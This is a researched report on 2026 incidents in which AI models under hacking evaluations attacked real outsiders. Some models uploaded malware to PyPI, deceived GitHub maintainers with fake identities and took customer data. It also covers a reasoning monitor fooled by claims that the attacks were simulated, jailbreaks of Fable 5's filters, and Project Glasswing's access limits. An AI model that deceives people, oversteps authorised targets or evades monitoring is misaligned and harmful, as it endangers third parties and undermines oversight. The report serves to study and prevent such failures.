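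| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software on a public site | 15 real systems ran it, and one security company lost credentials | Session timed out |
| Internal research model | Lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule | Scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's systems | Recognised a real company and stopped |

Anthropic considered the Opus 4.7 incident the most damaging of the first three. The fictional company had almost the same name as a real one, whose website was easy to break into. The agents reached a database with several hundred rows of live customer data. In the most aggressive of the four runs, the agent downloaded every user's email address, read private chats and deleted an account.

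Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software comes, to get the fictional company to install it. Other PyPI users could have installed it too. PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in sandboxes to inspect them. One of these scanners leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

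The test's sandbox had a gap, but the outsiders' own sandboxes limited the harm. An ordinary programmer who installed the package during that hour might not have been using a sandbox.

The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions, and without the review the victims might never have found out. Anthropic has since notified everyone affected.

### The incident that the first review missed

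The fourth incident was the earliest, dating from January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, while collecting transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) for an outside investigation by METR. The July review had relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant runs, and the agent had overlooked a set that also had internet access. To choose which runs to check, Anthropic needed to know which machines were online, and it had already been wrong about that.

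It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

In the January run, the model accidentally cut off its own target by giving it a network address that another machine was using. This made the task impossible, and the model tried to quit, but a fault in Anthropic's test software stopped the quit command from working. The model tried to quit seven more times, and between attempts it looked for other ways to finish and broke into a stranger's computer.

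A working way to give up might have prevented this, as it might have at OpenAI. Anthropic has since tested this on its internal research model by replaying the run from the moment the model discovered that its target was gone, this time telling it that it could end a broken task without penalty. The model gave up within four turns every time.

### Irregular's explanation

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published on August 14, attributes the name clash to "human oversight". Staff normally check that a fictional company doesn't share its name with a real one, but this website was obscure and they missed it. Irregular often has only two or three days to run thousands of simulations. It says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run. It also says they were hard to spot in logs full of attacks.

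Irregular also says that all the public disclosures concern one underlying issue, from a single test scenario, and are "not materially separate incidents". This seems inconsistent with Anthropic's account, in which each of the first three incidents had a different fictional scenario and victim. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objects that a shared cause doesn't turn several incidents into one. The company has not published a total.

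Other Irregular customers had the same problem. Meta said that a misconfiguration at Irregular had given one of its models internet access and that the model had exploited a flaw in an outside service, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Shepparton News reported that OpenAI had disclosed a similar case at Irregular, separate from the Hugging Face attack. A mistake at one testing company had exposed outsiders to models from three developers. A shared supplier repeats the same mistake for every customer, whereas developers that built their own test environments would probably have made different ones.

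### An open connection at AISI

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers an experiment that compared an existing cyber range with a new one. AISI tested seven models on the two ranges in a total of 122 runs, with the developers' hacking filters switched off. The agents worked in virtual machines, and AISI deliberately gave them internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would.

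In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations that nobody had authorised.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the two models were equally likely to overstep. But the test assumes that the runs were independent, and they weren't. One agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts and files it had left there. AISI says that most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort. The difference between the models may well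 be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than these counts suggest.

Those messages also show a less obvious risk of internet access. AISI had given each agent its own virtual machine, but agents can still communicate through any public website where they can post.

In the worst incident, an agent running Mythos 5 found an open-source project on GitHub that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. It proposed a change that contained malicious code, then invented people to vouch for it. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces AISI's diagram of what followed. The agent emailed the project's two maintainers under false names. When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it and used a second account to post what looked like an independent endorsement. In its reasoning, it planned to wait a few minutes between the posts so they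 wouldn't look coordinated.

A maintainer refused the change. Another member of the public, who suspected the code, opened it in their own sandbox, which the agent was briefly able to access. AISI found no resulting harm but admits that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

### A late alarm and a fast response

On the morning of July 28, AISI's security team received an alert that data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes, and within an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

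The alert came late, though the response to it was fast. The unsanctioned activity had started on July 25, and AISI's timeline of the worst case spans 34.5 hours. General security monitoring raised the alert, because there was no monitoring of the test itself. The agent had turned to Tor only because GitHub restricted some of its activity. Without those restrictions, AISI might have learned of the attack from its victims.

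No agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. The virtual machines protected AISI's servers throughout, but AISI had deliberately left out network isolation, so strangers on GitHub had no protection except their own caution.

Willison was most surprised that AISI had run these agents with no network restrictions. He found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given the open access and the missing filters. AISI says it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. It had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and concedes it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

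### Realism and people who never agreed to take part

There is a serious case for letting a test agent go online, because real attackers look up flaws, download tools and read documentation. A model that seems harmless without internet access might be dangerous with it, and a developer that underestimates its model may release it with safeguards that are too weak. In the formula for expected harm, a more realistic test raises the risk during the experiment but can reduce the harm afterwards by helping the developer make a better decision about release. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical for this reason.

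That argument does little to excuse Irregular's own incidents, because the internet access in those cases was neither controlled nor intended. The hidden connection also made the measurements less reliable. Anthropic's internal research model spent a long stretch of its run trying to work out whether the internet it could reach was real, a skill the test wasn't meant to measure.

The main objection is about consent, since the owner of a cyber range can permit attacks on it but not on the rest of the internet. The Record points out that the Irregular incidents could raise questions under computer misuse and data protection laws, and that the victims never agreed to be targets. The victims also bear a risk, while most of the benefit goes to the developer and its future users.

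The need for realism also justifies only some kinds of internet access. Most of the realism comes from what an agent can bring in, while most of the danger to third parties comes from what it can send out. AISI opened the connection so that its agents could fetch tools. It learned something important when an agent deceived a stranger, but testing whether the agent could solve the range didn't require a real stranger.

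Four compromises are available, and a laboratory can combine them.

| Compromise | What the agent can still use | Who remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Approved destinations only | The real sites on the list | Everyone who uses those sites |
| Stored copies | Whatever staff saved in advance | Nobody outside, while the sandbox holds |
| Live monitoring | The whole internet, until the monitor steps in | Anyone the agent reaches first |
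| Written scope | The whole internet | Everyone, if the model disregards the limits |

A list of approved destinations would have blocked the scan of 9,000 addresses and the attack on the company that was targeted because of its name. But the most elaborate attacks in these cases took place on PyPI and GitHub, which are among the first sites a researcher would approve. The laboratory could allow downloads and block uploads, but the connection would still be live, and OpenAI's agents got out through a service for fetching packages.

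Stored copies, which the Toronto team used for its imitation internet, protect outsiders best, and for some attacks the test loses very little realism. Anthropic isn't sure whether uploading a malicious package was the intended solution to its exercise, but thinks it's plausible. A private copy of the registry inside the range would have let the model try the same attack and the researchers score it, with no risk to anyone.

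Live monitoring preserves the most realism, but the monitor has to distinguish permitted attacks from forbidden ones. Anthropic tested several of its monitors on the transcripts. One that reads a model's reasoning flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning repeatedly described everything as simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the rate rose to about 50%. Monitors that Anthropic built after the incidents to block escapes caught this behaviour reliably, though recognising a past attack is easier than anticipating a new one.

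A written scope lists the systems the agent may touch. It takes the least effort of the four, and Anthropic thinks it might have been enough to keep its models off the internet, but the company's later experiments had more mixed results. Researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. The original run was far longer, at almost 1,900 actions. The replays began when the model was already close to a harmful act, so a limit stated at the outset may work better, but a laboratory would be unwise to rely on it alone.

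Stored copies are the best default for a test that doesn't need a live connection, because they don't depend on the model's behaviour or a monitor's speed. If a test needs the live internet, the laboratory has to use the other three measures together and accept some remaining risk to strangers.

### Operational failure or faulty models

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the test, and alignment is how well a model's behavior matches what its developers want. Anthropic had told the models that they were offline and ordered them to attack, so the models could reasonably have assumed that whatever they found was part of the exercise. None of them broke out of anything, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* took a similar view to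 Anthropic's in September: "The cause was not a model deciding to break out."

By then Anthropic had changed its mind, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said about them. Its researchers had replayed the incidents with altered evidence, questioned the models partway through, and examined their internal workings. They identified two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness.

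The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated what it saw as real in about 1% of its actions. The researchers then edited the record to make the real internet harder to overlook. The model flagged more often that the systems might be real, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned the PyPI upload only when the record included an explicit statement that the site was live and public.

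Opus 4.7 had a different fault. It recognised that the company was real but assumed, without checking, that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. The attacks stopped completely when researchers added an explicit note that access was prohibited.

The internal research model had been the most reassuring of the three in July because it stopped by itself when it recognised a real company. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original result may have been luck.

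AISI's case also counts against a purely operational explanation. AISI meant its agents to use the internet, so a false belief that they were offline can't easily explain what Mythos 5 did there. AISI found that a faulty prompt in some runs suggested there was no legitimate solution, but agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher didn't want. AISI is more cautious and says it can't yet tell when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

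The setup alone does not explain the behaviour, because different models behaved differently in the same setup. Anthropic built a simulated exercise with no legitimate solution and measured how often each model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33%, Opus 5 in 31% and Sonnet 5 in 12%. The tool that ran the exercise is designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the absolute rates are probably too high, but the differences between models are large.

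Anthropic partly blames one of its training decisions. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle and stopping. Staff found the version without them more usable, and it scored only slightly worse on alignment tests, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic is now "reasonably confident" that leaving out the exercises was a mistake.

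The July label was therefore right about prevention but understated the models' role. Anthropic still believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the machines had been offline, and closing the connection is the surest remedy. But while the open connection made harm possible, the amount of harm depended on the model, and Mythos 5 was unusually reckless.

It is less certain that newer models are safer. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 behaved better in Anthropic's simulations, and whenever they acted harmfully, they had first concluded, correctly, that the environment was fake. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model in follow-up tests of the GitHub case, but disagreed about why its successors did better. One explanation is improved training. The other is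 that newer models are better at noticing tests, in which case their good results may not carry over to the real internet.

### New rules for outside evaluators

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after the incidents. They resumed under a set of practices that it published on August 31 in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It asks every organisation that tests these models with reduced safeguards to commit to them, and follows them itself:

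- Run hacking tests in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default, and check the configuration before every evaluation. The only outside connection should be to the model, with the access keys kept outside the sandbox.
- Before the real test, have the model look for ways out of the sandbox, under close human supervision and without internet access.
- Confirm that each task is solvable in principle.
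- State in every prompt which targets, actions and networks are allowed.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout, and end the run if it leaves the permitted scope.

If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its permitted limits.

Under the rule on prompts, evaluators should write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If the network is open by mistake, the instruction still makes sense, but the second sentence is false and gives the model a reason to treat everything real as fake.

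Evaluators can follow the rule on solvable tasks without making tests easier if they remove only the impossible tasks and keep those that no model has solved yet.

These practices would have addressed each of the known causes at Irregular. They also add layers of protection, which matters because Anthropic admits it had relied largely on one, the configuration of the environment. But partners have to carry out these practices, sometimes within two or three days. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that Irregular should have solved its monitoring problem before offering testing services. CyberScoop noted in *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* that the company gave few details of its fixes. Irregular has promised a white paper on best practice, including standards for internet access.

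AISI is making similar changes. It is adding finer network controls to its cyber ranges, and staff must now justify internet access for each test. It is also introducing monitors that can block actions during a test, checking that tasks can be solved by the intended route, and auditing past evaluations for behaviour it may have missed.

### An outside review still to come

Nearly everything known about these incidents comes from the organisations that ran the tests. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its four incidents, giving METR access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period in question. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended. AISI said in August that it also intended to commission a review from METR and was working out the scope.

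METR does not appear to have published findings on either case. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examines a different document. The reviewers had access only to that document, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication.

METR, which also runs hacking tests, said on August 31 that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents attacking third parties, and promised a fuller account (METR, 2026). An initial scan can miss incidents, as Anthropic's did with one that was already six months old.

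## Claude Mythos Preview and limits on who gets a model

Mythos 5, the most reckless model in those tests, succeeded Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had decided not to put on general sale. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had an equally capable model. This programme, Project Glasswing, is an example of release-gating. It was meant to reduce both the number of hostile users and each one's chance of success, because attackers gain nothing from a flaw that someone has already fixed.

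### The tests behind the decision

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its safety tests, the model could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic limited the model's release because of these results.

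Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement, reports that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine. Maintainers had fixed the OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux flaws before Anthropic described them.

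The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) similarly found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, work that would take human professionals days. The testers had told it to attack and given it access to the network, so the results don't show whether it would attack without being told to.

Anthropic restricted access to the model voluntarily and could reverse that decision at any time. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, did not require the restriction, and the company judged the overall risk of catastrophe to be low.

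### The partners and their terms

Eleven launch partners joined Anthropic in the programme, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. All of them could use the model only for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

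The partners were to look for flaws in their own systems and in the open-source software they rely on, fix what they found, and share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The new group included more providers of power, water and healthcare than the first, which had few. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The partners' head start was temporary at first, but in October Anthropic moved them into a permanent programme that vets users and has three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply.

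### More flaws than people could repair

An update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 22, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave no total for repairs by all the partners, to protect users who hadn't yet installed them.

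It was more forthcoming about open-source software, where it had scanned over 1,000 projects itself.

| Open-source flaws by May 22 | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected, of any severity | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
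| Of those reported, repaired | 75 |

The model was usually right that a flaw existed, but it often overrated the severity. The main delay was the time people needed to reproduce each flaw, write a report and design a repair, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. The 530 include some that nobody had checked, because some maintainers preferred the raw findings.

Forty-five days after the launch, only 14% of the reported flaws had a known repair. Anthropic expected many more repairs to follow, and it may have missed some that maintainers made without announcing them. Still, companies using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on sale, had repaired over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says this is because those companies were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. Having more people to do the work would help those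 volunteers more than a longer head start.

### How large the jump was

Restricting access to a model is worthwhile only if the model is well ahead of what attackers can already use. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a group that tracks AI progress, distinguishes the skill of finding a flaw from that of writing an attack that exploits it.

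Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of tests into an index of how well models write attacks. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had found the two models roughly equal, but they often relied on results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or on tests where both models scored close to the maximum.

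The gain in finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, publicly recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also brought a surge of spending, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool that its maintainers had already scanned with other AI tools. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that Mythos Preview did better than those tools.

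Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage in this work was fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter. Partners' experience varied. Cloudflare considered the model's false-alarm rate better than human testers'. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports a rate of about 30% at Palo Alto Networks for a group of models that included Mythos Preview. That rate fell once the models had more information about the systems they were searching.

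The model's clearest lead was therefore in writing working attacks, the skill criminals would most want, which is a good reason to have kept the model from the public. It is less certain that defenders needed this model in particular. A working attack helps them confirm that a flaw is real, but some of Glasswing's benefit may have come from the credits and publicity, which Anthropic could have offered with a model it already sold.

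### A race in which the defender has more to do

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) use game theory to work out when a laboratory should release a new model to a defender and an attacker. The laboratory moves first and can release the model to everyone, give it to the defender some weeks before the attacker, or keep it from both. The defender and the attacker then compete over the same flaws, each taking one action a week.

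The attacker has to find a flaw and write an attack. The defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a repair, and then wait about nine weeks for all users to install it. Every action except shipping can fail, and a better AI model makes failure less likely. An action that succeeds one week in four takes four weeks on average, so adding up the average times gives the average length of each side's path. The table shows these lengths for a single flaw, using Landolt and colleagues' success rates for Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Opus 4.6.

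| Who has which model | Attack ready | Repair shipped | First to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |

When both sides get the better model, the attacker saves 4.6 weeks and the defender only 3. This is partly because Landolt and colleagues think Mythos Preview improved most at writing attacks. A model that improved equally at every skill could still help the defender little, because writing a repair faster doesn't make users install it any faster.

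The full game can include several flaws at once and lets the attacker learn about a flaw from the published repair. In this version, giving both sides each new model from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and barely changed the defender's losses. Giving Mythos Preview to the defender 24 weeks early brought the frequency back to 0.27.

Landolt and colleagues tested how much the result depended on their inputs by solving the game for 150 random draws of the success rates at each of four model releases. Giving the defender early access was the best policy in 80–95% of draws, depending on the release, and in 95% for Mythos Preview.

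Those percentages are less reassuring than they look because the success rates are a language model's estimates. GPT-5.1 played five security experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and estimated the rates from benchmark results. The draws vary the rates only by about as much as the five disagreed, so they can't reveal an error that all five shared. Every draw also uses the same game structure, and the results depend heavily on its assumption that defenders have more steps to complete. That assumption is realistic, but 95% isn't the probability that Anthropic made the right decision.

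The best length for the head start is even less certain. In the game, it was 24 weeks with two flaws and typically 12 with one, but both figures depend on a penalty for delay that the researchers chose because no public data exist. Landolt and colleagues offer the game as a guide to strategy, not exact timing. In practice, Anthropic put a related model, Fable 5, on general sale after nine weeks, with safeguards meant to block its most dangerous uses.

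The game also assumes a single defender, a single laboratory and a gate that never leaks. None of these was true of Glasswing.

### Users whom Anthropic never approved

A handful of people in a private online forum reportedly gained unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day it was announced and then used it regularly, though not for cybersecurity. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) attributes this to a Bloomberg story of April 21, which drew on documents and an unnamed source. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that one of them worked as a contractor for Anthropic, and that the group still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

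Anthropic has confirmed much less. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside supplier's systems. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*, the company had found no evidence that the activity went beyond its suppliers or affected its own systems. It does not appear to have published the outcome.

"Leaked" is probably too strong a word, because the reports describe people using the model and none claims that they copied its files. Anthropic could therefore still shut them out. Limiting who gets the model also keeps most of its benefit after a small breach, because a few curious people are far less dangerous than everyone who could otherwise have bought access.

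The breach shows how hard it is to control access through other organisations. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that each new partner made a leak more likely. If 3,000 people each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting in an outsider, the chance of at least one breach would be about 95%. Lindner also said that China must already have broken in, but he offered no evidence beyond the ease of this breach.

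### Rival models and unfinished repairs

Perfect control over Mythos Preview would not have stopped another company from releasing a similar model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. Epoch AI's estimate implies that if hacking ability had kept to its earlier trend, other models would have matched Mythos Preview in about November 2026, though the interval runs from July 2026 to May 2027.

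Attackers could get some kinds of help sooner. Epoch AI notes that the security startup AISLE found that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in millions of lines of code, but attackers could already use such models to search the same software that Glasswing's partners were searching.

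Once attackers have an equally good model, they can find any flaw that defenders have left open. As of May, Anthropic had confirmed 827 serious open-source flaws that it hadn't yet reported, and had reported 455 others that it hadn't seen repaired. A flaw remains dangerous even after a repair is published, because the repair shows attackers where the flaw was while many users are still running the old version. A head start should therefore last long enough for developers to write repairs and for users to install them.

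Anthropic acknowledged this problem and urged developers to ship fixes sooner. Its advice to everyone else, to update faster and use stronger authentication, was much like the Toronto team's.

### Who counts as a defender

Glasswing gave the best available tool to some of the richest companies in the world. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the programme as limited to "a few major technology companies", which overlooks the 40 or so other organisations but fairly describes its most prominent members. Small software firms and most hospitals had to wait, and Lindner expects AI-driven attacks to hit smaller companies hardest. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the choice, because it sells its models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which were all launch partners.

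Anthropic's main reply is that the partners maintain software that billions of people use, so their repairs protect people who never use the model. This works well for a browser that updates itself, less well for a hospital that takes months to install an update, and not at all for flaws in a small company's own code.

Anthropic also points to the June expansion, for which it chose organisations largely by how many people an attack on them would harm. For most of them, it estimated more than 100 million. But it had admitted only about 200 organisations by June, and it comes close to conceding the objection when it accepts that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need tools this strong.

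A better reply is that equal access would have given attackers the model too. If Landolt and colleagues are right, a small company is safer when only its suppliers have the model than when everyone does, including the company itself. That justifies restricting access, but it doesn't justify any particular list of members or explain why one company should choose them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that governments are now moving this decision out of open politics and into national security channels.

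### The government's part in deciding

In Executive Order 14409 of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump told US agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to help decide which models had enough hacking ability to be covered. Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner, and choose those partners together with officials. The government would therefore get access before even a limited release such as Glasswing.

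The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. Just Security pointed out that it could not lawfully have done so without authority from an existing statute or a new one passed by Congress.

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used its existing export powers to bar foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both models on June 9, Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to Glasswing partners. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality right away, so it cut off everyone's access to both models, including the partners' access to Mythos 5. Its other models stayed available.

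According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and, in one case, written a demonstration attack. Anthropic says weaker models, including its rivals', could do the same. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details and that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases. The government has not published its full reasoning, so this account comes mostly from Anthropic, the company it penalised.

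On June 26, the department allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", as Fortune (2026) reported. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops harmless requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026).

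OpenAI was affected next. On June 26, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose identities it had shared with officials. The administration approved a wider launch on July 8. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after what happened to Anthropic, no developer could treat such a request as voluntary.

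The think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects that without public rules, officials could favour a political party or a company in which they had an interest. It doesn't claim that this has happened. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June decision "entirely arbitrary", because it followed no agreed threshold and came after customers were already using the model. Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, provided it acts under a clear and transparent law.

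The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. De Mooy (2026) criticised this secrecy at the time in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the text was still not public in October, so it was unclear which models it covered and who could see it. Conner also wrote the think tank's article, so the two pieces aren't independent criticisms. There is a reasonable case for keeping the hacking tests secret, since a developer who knew them could train a model to score low. The case for keeping the rules for choosing trusted partners secret seems weaker, because outsiders need those rules to check whether the government is choosing fairly.

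Even if the framework were fair, it would have a large gap because it leaves out open models, including advanced Chinese ones such as Kimi K3 and Qwen, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for those models because it depends on developers' cooperation, and laboratories in rival countries have little reason to cooperate.

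## Claude Fable, Whetstones and limits on what a released thing can do

Project Glasswing could keep Mythos Preview from attackers only while Anthropic controlled who used it. Capability-scoping limits what recipients can do with what they receive, so it is meant to help even when some of them are hostile. Anthropic has tried this with Claude Fable, a model that anyone can buy, which still has all its dangerous abilities behind a filter that Anthropic runs. Zihan Luo of the Communication University of China has tried it with a program that generates malware variants, offered as a set of downloadable files without the dangerous parts.

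### One model with two names

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are "the same underlying model", according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic sells it to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has fewer.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the June announcement of the first pair, describes separate AI systems, called classifiers, that check for misuse. If they flag a request as related to hacking, to biology or chemistry, or to copying the model's abilities into a rival model, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. SC Media reported that the check has two stages. The first looks for signs of misuse in the model's internal activity, and a classifier then makes the final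 decision on anything it flags.

Strictly speaking, Anthropic has limited a service rather than a model, since anyone who stole the model files would have Mythos without the filter. Ordinary customers never have the files, so for them Fable is a model that does less.

### What Fable's filter blocks

After restoring access to Fable 5 in July, Anthropic published the four categories that its cybersecurity classifiers distinguish.

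| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, worms, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, escaping a virtual machine | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
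| Benign | Secure coding, installing updates, responding to an incident | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic blocks much of the third category on purpose. It calls this a safety margin, and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so the filter should miss fewer harmful ones. The margin also helps when someone finds a jailbreak, a way past the safeguards, because a minor jailbreak may only unlock answers that were harmless anyway. Anthropic interprets the bypass that Amazon's researchers found in June this way.

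The published test results are good. One outside tester sent Fable 5 harmful single requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences, some of them using 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the model complied with none. Participants in a bug bounty programme searched for over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which would let a user work as if the safeguards were absent. However, UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief test, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch attackers before they cause large-scale harm.

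These results come from tests. Anthropic's announcements don't include a count of real attacks prevented, which would be hard to produce because a blocked request rarely shows what its sender would have done with the answer.

The figures on legitimate requests are also incomplete. At launch, the safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but most Fable users aren't doing security work. If one session in 25 involved security, they could interrupt all of those sessions and the average would still be 4%.

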